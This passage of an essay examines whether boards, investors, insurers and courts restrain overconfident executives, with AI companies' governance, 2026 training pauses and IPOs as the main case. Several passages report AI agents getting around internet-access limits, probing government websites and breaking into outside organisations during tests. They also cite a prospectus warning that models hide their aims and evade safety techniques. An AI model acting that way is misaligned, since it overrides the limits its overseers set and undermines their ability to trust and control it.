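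The figures here come from their 2014 working paper, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*. It has about 22,000 observations from 1992 to 2012, each covering one company in one year. Confidence is the profit that a chief executive could make by using the average available option, as a share of the stock price. The main equation, slightly simplified, is:

Investment = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*SC* + controls

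*C* is confidence, and *S* is 0 before 2002 and 1 from then on. The link between confidence and investment is therefore *b*₂ before the Act and *b*₂ + *b*₃ after it. Comparing how investment changed under more and less confident executives removes the effect of anything that affected all companies equally, such as a general fall in spending.

| What confidence is linked with | Link before the Act | Link after the Act |
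|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, compared with others in the industry | 1.883 | 0.483 |
| Capital spending, comparing each company with itself over time | 1.450 | 0.538 |
| Market value relative to assets, comparing each company with itself | 0.094 | 0.239 |

The link with capital spending fell by about 74% in the first comparison and 63% in the second. Companies with overconfident leaders also took less risk and paid higher dividends. Their acquisitions did better over the following years, although investors' immediate reaction did not change significantly. The rise in market value suggests that the spending these companies cut was mostly wasteful.

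Share prices had also just collapsed around 2002, which matters because the measure of confidence depends on them. Malmendier and Tate warn about this weakness in measures based on the older data, which do not show when each option expires. A chief executive can look confident merely because the company's shares have risen, and such companies are often growing fast and investing heavily. If the crash hit those companies hardest, their spending would have fallen even if directors had done nothing.

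Banerjee and colleagues' best answer is a comparison with companies that had independent directors before the Act. Overconfident executives at those companies mostly did not change their behaviour significantly. This also helps to separate the effect of directors from that of the Act's other provisions. The Act made executives at both groups of companies certify their accounts personally and face heavier penalties for fraud, so if those provisions had caused the change, executives at the companies with independent directors should have changed too.

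But only about 7,500 observations had the information needed for this comparison, so a real change could have gone undetected, as in Desch's fair tests. The evidence that investment changed after the Act is convincing. Independent directors are a plausible cause, but the evidence for that is weaker.

Banerjee and colleagues report that chief executives' measured overconfidence was fairly stable over time, but executives acted on it less after the Act. The study therefore does not show that they became better judges of their own plans, although Ross (2016), in a summary for the CFA Institute, writes that overconfidence declined. Directors may have made executives demand better odds, which would be accountability, or simply refused to approve some of their projects, which would be a veto.

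Punishment after the event also seems to restrain overconfident executives somewhat. In *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, Banerjee and colleagues find that companies with overconfident leaders are more likely to be sued by groups of shareholders, and that these leaders appear to moderate their behaviour afterwards.

### Why boards hire overconfident people

Directors may want to preserve some of a chief executive's overconfidence. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied American companies from 1993 to 2003. Companies with overconfident leaders spent more on innovation. Even for a given amount of research spending, they obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The advantage appeared only in innovative industries. A 2010 version of the paper also found that these companies' share returns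 varied more but that their sales, profits and market value were no lower.

This seems to conflict with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that, before the Act, investors valued research spending less when the chief executive was overconfident. Both findings could be right, because a company can produce many patents that cost more than they are worth, and Banerjee and colleagues studied all industries, including those in which overconfident leaders had no advantage in innovation. Neither study randomly assigned leaders to companies, but Hirshleifer and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out recently appointed chief executives, which makes it less likely that innovative companies were simply hiring confident people.

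Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, offer a reason for boards to choose overconfident chief executives. Managers who dislike risk turn down some projects that their shareholders would want, and a little overconfidence offsets this. In the paper's model, a board trying to maximise the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, but it dismisses chief executives who are far too confident or far too timid.

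The formula for required odds shows how this could happen. Suppose success is worth 1 to shareholders and failure costs them 1, so they want the company to act at odds above 0.50. A chief executive who also expects a personal loss of 1 from failure would require odds of 0.67. If the chief executive overestimates the chance of success by 0.17, this offsets the extra caution, and the company acts when the true odds are above 0.50, as the board wants.

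If failure would also impose a loss of 4 on people outside the company, the chance of success should be above 0.83 before the company goes ahead, but shareholders' interests give the board no reason to require that. A board that works well for investors can therefore leave a dangerous amount of overconfidence in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures meant to make directors consider the public as well.

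### Who can dismiss the leader of an AI company?

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI, with a duty to its mission and not to investors. On 17 November four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered to hire him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

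The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is not a clear case of a board restraining overconfidence, because a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, traced it to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about safety or the pace of development. But it shows that a legal right to remove a leader gives a board little power if the staff will leave with him. The directors had given employees very little explanation and had not persuaded them.

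OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and held a stake in it worth about $130 billion, according to the board's chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded concessions before allowing the change, including the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, those directors are allowed to consider only the mission.

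The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model and require the company to reduce risks, according to Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring. These are strong powers because directors can use them before anything goes wrong.

The people who hold these powers are less separate from the company than its structure implies. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also joined the company board they oversee. The exception is Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who attends as an observer without a vote. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation also shares its right to dismiss the company's directors, so others with that right could remove a director who annoyed them, although only the Foundation could choose a replacement.

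The rule that directors consider only the mission removes one reason to race, the investors' loss if a rival wins. But a director who believes a rival would handle the technology worse could still approve a risky project for the sake of the mission.

Anthropic's version is a group of five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to AI.

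A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, while *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a reason to doubt that the trust could ever defy stockholders. Even if no such vote is held, the trustees may avoid decisions that would provoke one. The trust's best-known decisions have been appointments, including the directors Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. It also gained a new trustee in January 2026, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Anthropic, 2026). The choice of directors could matter a great deal later, but it does not show whether those directors would stop a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

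Meta has no such check on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could therefore replace any directors who tried to dismiss him, even if every other shareholder opposed him.

Mark Zuckerberg's record shows why the studies of innovation and of takeovers can both be right. A stronger board might have stopped both his purchase of Instagram and his investment in virtual reality. He agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 before seriously consulting his board, and it became one of the industry's most successful acquisitions. The virtual reality investment lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024.

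### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, three AI companies held back work they had wanted to do, so we can look at whether their boards influenced those decisions.

| Company | What it held back | Reported cause | Who could have forced it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | A serious incident in July | The Foundation and its safety committee |
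| OpenAI, September | Training and other use of its most capable models with outside tools | Further incidents involving its agents | The same |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Incidents during tests | Its board |
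| Meta, by September | The launch of a Muse model | Concerns about safety and security | Nobody but Zuckerberg |

OpenAI describes the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). The immediate cause of the September pause was an incident, though accounts differ in detail. Press Trust of India reported that the pause followed a training run in which an agent got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites.

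It is unclear what part OpenAI's directors played in shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. The safety committee exists to make such decisions, and it may have blocked the release. Managers may instead have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to block it, or for their own reasons, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

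Anthropic announced its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The role of its directors is no clearer than that of OpenAI's directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg disclosed the delay himself, according to ETV Bharat. Fear of dismissal could not have motivated him, but fear of lawsuits, regulators or an embarrassing failure could have, as could honest concern.

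Government pressure was also growing. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its July incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, too late to have caused the August pause. Neither is known to have ordered anyone to stop, and Trump was rejecting new limits on AI at the time. The White House Accord's call for a board committee on AI also came after the pause, at the end of September.

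The timing suggests that the companies learned more from failures than from their boards' foresight. The directors did not prevent the incidents, whatever they knew. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had announced a much wider pause by 25 September, so it had probably been too confident that its first set of changes was enough. Incidents like these give companies the quick, repeated feedback that helped forecasters become more accurate and that leaders who start wars rarely get, but this feedback is useful only while the failures are small enough to survive.

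### Pressure from outside the boardroom

Employees may have more power over an AI company's leader than its directors do. A letter from employees in July 2026 added to the pressure on the industry, but it is hard to attribute any particular pause to it because the incidents came at about the same time. The events of November 2023 suggest that such a letter matters most when its signers are ready to leave. Employees do not always push for caution, however, and in that case they defended a chief executive against the board.

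The most prominent call for restraint came from a chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised to do the same.

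Evaluators could correct a leader's false confidence if they see the evidence early and can speak freely. But no board can solve the problem of competition alone, because stopping its own company makes a rival more likely to win. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause in some circumstances where competitors might go ahead. An agreement among companies would make it less risky for each of them to hold back.

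Amodei's essay is also some evidence that not every leader of an AI company is blindly overconfident, although a company may gain from asking its rivals to slow down. An agreement to slow down would have to include people who disagree with him. Within days of the essay, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Meta's directors have no practical way to make him join.

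## Do investors and markets restrain overconfident companies?

Investors who cannot dismiss a chief executive can still penalise an overconfident company by selling their shares or refusing to put up more money. They have good reason to check an AI company's belief that its product will make a profit, because they lose money if that belief is wrong, but much less reason to check its belief that the product will be safe.

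### Why markets price safety badly

The people harmed by a dangerous product are often not the people who own the company, and limited liability further protects the owners. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay the rest of the company's debts. If a disaster does more harm than the company is worth, they bear only part of the loss, even if a court takes everything the company has.

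Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could earn another $50 billion by releasing a new AI system. With probability *d* the system causes a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm and bankrupts the company. The release benefits shareholders if 50(1 − *d*) is greater than 1,500*d*, so they would accept a risk of up to 3.2%. If we count everyone's losses, the limit is 0.5%.

Correcting investors' beliefs would not close this gap. If they think the risk is 1% and learn that it is 2%, the release's value to them falls from $34.5 billion to $19 billion. The company's value falls by about 1%, and investors still want to go ahead.

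Share prices are an even worse guide to the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in such a disaster. An investor who foresaw human extinction could not profit by betting against the company, so the share price is unlikely to reflect that forecast.

### Too many competitors

Competition should be better at correcting companies that wrongly expect to make a profit, because they lose money and eventually close, but it may not stop them from starting. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* with a game in which players decided whether to enter a market.

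In each round, players chose at the same time, without talking, whether to enter. The market had room for a fixed number of successful entrants, *c*, who shared $50, with more going to those who ranked higher. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out got nothing. If *E* players entered and *E* was at least *c*, their total profit in dollars was:

50 − 10(*E* − *c*)

Five entrants too many therefore wiped out the whole profit. In some rounds chance decided the ranking. In others it depended on how well players did in a quiz or a set of puzzles, which they took only after making all their decisions. The chance rounds showed how willing the same people were to gamble when skill didn't matter. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues business experiments, gives the results:

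| | Ranking by chance | Ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a total profit | 77% | 40% |
| Rounds with a total loss | 6% | 42% |
| Average total profit | $16.87 | -$1.56 |

By the formula, about 3.3 too many players entered the average chance round, and about 5.2 too many entered the average skill round. The experiment shows that people enter more readily when betting on their own ability. It does not show that overconfidence ruins whole industries, because the average loss was small, at $1.56 for all the entrants together.

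Players forecast how many others would enter, and in the skill rounds many entered even though they expected entrants as a group to lose money, so a failure to foresee the crowd does not fully explain their decisions. The effect was stronger when recruiters had told people in advance that the game would reward knowledge of sport or current events. Those who volunteered tended to think they were good at these subjects, but overlooked that the other volunteers thought so too. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect".

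Real entrepreneurs seem to make a similar mistake. In a 1988 survey by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave a business like theirs a chance that high.

Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a later experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered those that looked difficult. AI may fit this pattern well, since many companies build products on somebody else's model, which looks easy, while few try to train one of the world's most capable models, which looks very hard. The excess-entry result is therefore weaker evidence about the few companies training those models than about the many building products on them.

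Those leading companies also learn more than the players, who didn't see their ranking until the game was over. An AI company can compare its model with a rival's every few months, which should correct a false belief about who is ahead. The comparison won't reveal that a company has underrated a danger, because such a company spends less on precautions and looks more successful until something goes wrong. In the race model described earlier, it also puts pressure on its rivals to cut their own precautions.

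### Investors and the spending boom

The large technology companies have given investors many chances to object to their AI spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Three announcements show how investors reacted and what the companies did next.

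| Announcement | Planned capital spending | Shares | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $70–72 billion in 2025, with faster growth in 2026 | Fell about 11% the next day | In January 2026, Meta planned $115–135 billion for the year |
| Amazon, February 2026 | About $200 billion in 2026 | Fell more than 5% the next day | In July, Amazon raised the plan to about $220 billion |
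| Alphabet, July 2026 | $195–205 billion in 2026 | Fell | The plan was already an increase, from $175–185 billion in February |

Fortune reported Amazon's July figure, and SiliconANGLE reported Alphabet's increase and the fall in its shares. None of these falls was a reaction to AI spending alone, because each company published its quarterly results at the same time. Meta's October results also included a tax charge of nearly $16 billion.

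Even so, Meta and Amazon raised their spending after investors had pushed down their share prices. Meta's shares then rose by about 10% when it announced the much larger spending plan for 2026, along with strong advertising sales. Investors seem to have been judging whether Meta could afford the spending rather than whether it was excessive.

These companies could ignore a falling share price partly because they had large profits to spend. Malmendier and Tate's theory predicts this, since it holds that overconfident chief executives spend their company's cash freely and resist issuing shares they think are undervalued. Investors should have more influence over a company that needs their money, such as OpenAI.

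### OpenAI asks for less

In March 2026, after a funding round, OpenAI said it was worth $852 billion (Michigan Public, 2026). By June it was considering delaying its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, while Sam Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

Private investors then restrained OpenAI, whereas shareholders had not restrained Meta or Amazon. In September OpenAI proposed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it wanted no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI had also delayed its listing to the first half of 2027.

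A third less money is a real restraint, although the new valuation was still 47% above the one in March. The investors' reasons are less clear. OpenAI had suffered several incidents with its agents since July, and it had also paused work and shelved a new model. Investors were penalising recklessness if the incidents put them off, but caution if the shelved model did. They may instead have thought the price too high, as many investors were losing enthusiasm for AI companies that autumn.

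### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic had no such difficulty. Its last private round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. When it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, it sold shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set nine days earlier.

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any other (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American share indexes had reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

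Anthropic had committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company was betting on very fast growth. It made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter.

Six companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Suppliers of chips and computing can profit from an AI company's spending even if the AI company does not, so their investment is weaker evidence that they have checked its forecasts.

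Large commitments can also make a company less willing to slow down, because a pause cuts its revenue but not its bills. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed even if it uses little computing. But in the short run the IPO may have made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic's cash in September and its proceeds from the IPO came to about $211 billion, three times what it has to pay on its commitments in the first year.

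Dario Amodei similarly said on the day of the listing that Anthropic was in a stronger financial position and would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

#### What investors read about the risks

An American company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, describing what could hurt the investment. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

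Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models had become better at hiding their aims and getting around some safety techniques, so it might become less able to measure whether they were safe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes Anthropic's admission that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it.

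Anthropic's plan for making money adds to these risks. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also tells investors that models built this way could pass on hard-to-detect flaws, and that new models could arrive too fast for the company to make them safe.

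It is hard to know how seriously to take a list like this, because companies have a legal reason to mention every danger. Investors can't easily sue over a risk they were told about. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that long lists are common. thezvi complains that Anthropic instead played down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Such warnings did not stop investors from paying more than the company had first asked. They may have thought he was wrong, or they may have agreed with him but seen no reason to pay less, since every other investment would also be worthless if AI destroyed humanity.

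Anthropic wrote that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its own business. This gives investors a reason to care about other companies' safety, and those who own shares in several AI companies should want all of them to be careful. But each company gains by moving faster than the others, and Anthropic warned that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could damage its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

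#### Who has the votes

Public shareholders who worry about safety cannot remove Anthropic's leaders. Its seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, leaving 49.9% for all the ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent trustees described earlier, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' control ends only if the number of them in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days, and then only after another 450 days, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

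The founders can therefore slow down or speed up without fearing a shareholder revolt. thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares. But they are likely to sell in response to anything that threatens profits, including a long pause for safety.

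### Insurers and courts

Insurance could make companies pay for danger before a disaster happens. If an AI system had a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover it. An insurer that inspected the company's precautions could charge careful companies less, so even a chief executive who was certain nothing would go wrong would have a reason to take care.

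This works only if insurers will sell the cover. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also called the AI insurance market young and said the company might be unable to buy some kinds of cover on reasonable terms or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from chatbots' mistakes, but in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI said it was worth in March 2026.

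Insurance exclusions leave a company to pay for its own accidents, which should make it more careful. But a company could not pay the full cost of the largest disasters, and limited liability protects its owners from having to pay the rest.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident might cause. It limited operators' liability and promised government money beyond what insurers would pay. This helped the industry grow, but operators still did not have to pay for all the damage an accident could cause.

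Courts have so far dealt with much smaller harms. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, one of the largest copyright settlements ever, to settle a claim that it had used pirated books. The payment was about 0.1% of the company's value at its offer price, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

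These plaintiffs could point to someone who had already suffered a loss. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is now suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Their case is harder because American courts usually require an injury that has happened or is about to happen. The groups may therefore struggle to win before a catastrophe, and a later win could be useless.

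The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this. When a company's carelessness causes a small accident, he thinks courts should also charge it for the uninsurable disaster that the same carelessness could have caused. Suppose a practice leads to 99 small accidents for every disaster costing $100 billion. Adding about $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the company pay for the disaster in advance. But a judge would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and a company that thought the estimate absurd would appeal.

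### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had promised not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. This self-imposed penalty did not depend on investors, insurers or courts. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

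Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors kept going. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that a company that had fallen behind could do less useful safety research. In place of the promise, it committed to publishing its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

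Critics took the change as a sign that voluntary restraint does not last. Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time that he could see the reasons for the change but worried that, without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it works badly as a rule for the whole industry. If every company pauses only when it has a significant lead, none of them will pause when the race is close, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. Reporting may help outsiders estimate the risk more accurately, but it requires less caution from the company than a duty to stop would.

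Anthropic's old promise may not have been worth much. The company had never publicly stopped training a model because of it, and was only lightly bound by a promise it could withdraw when keeping it became expensive. In August 2026, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training even though the promise was no longer in place.

The company did resist some pressure. In the same month that it changed the policy, it refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost a customer over the refusal, but its revenue kept growing. A long pause could have made it lose its place in the race, and it would no longer promise to take that risk alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic took the same position in its prospectus in October, saying it would accept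 outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.
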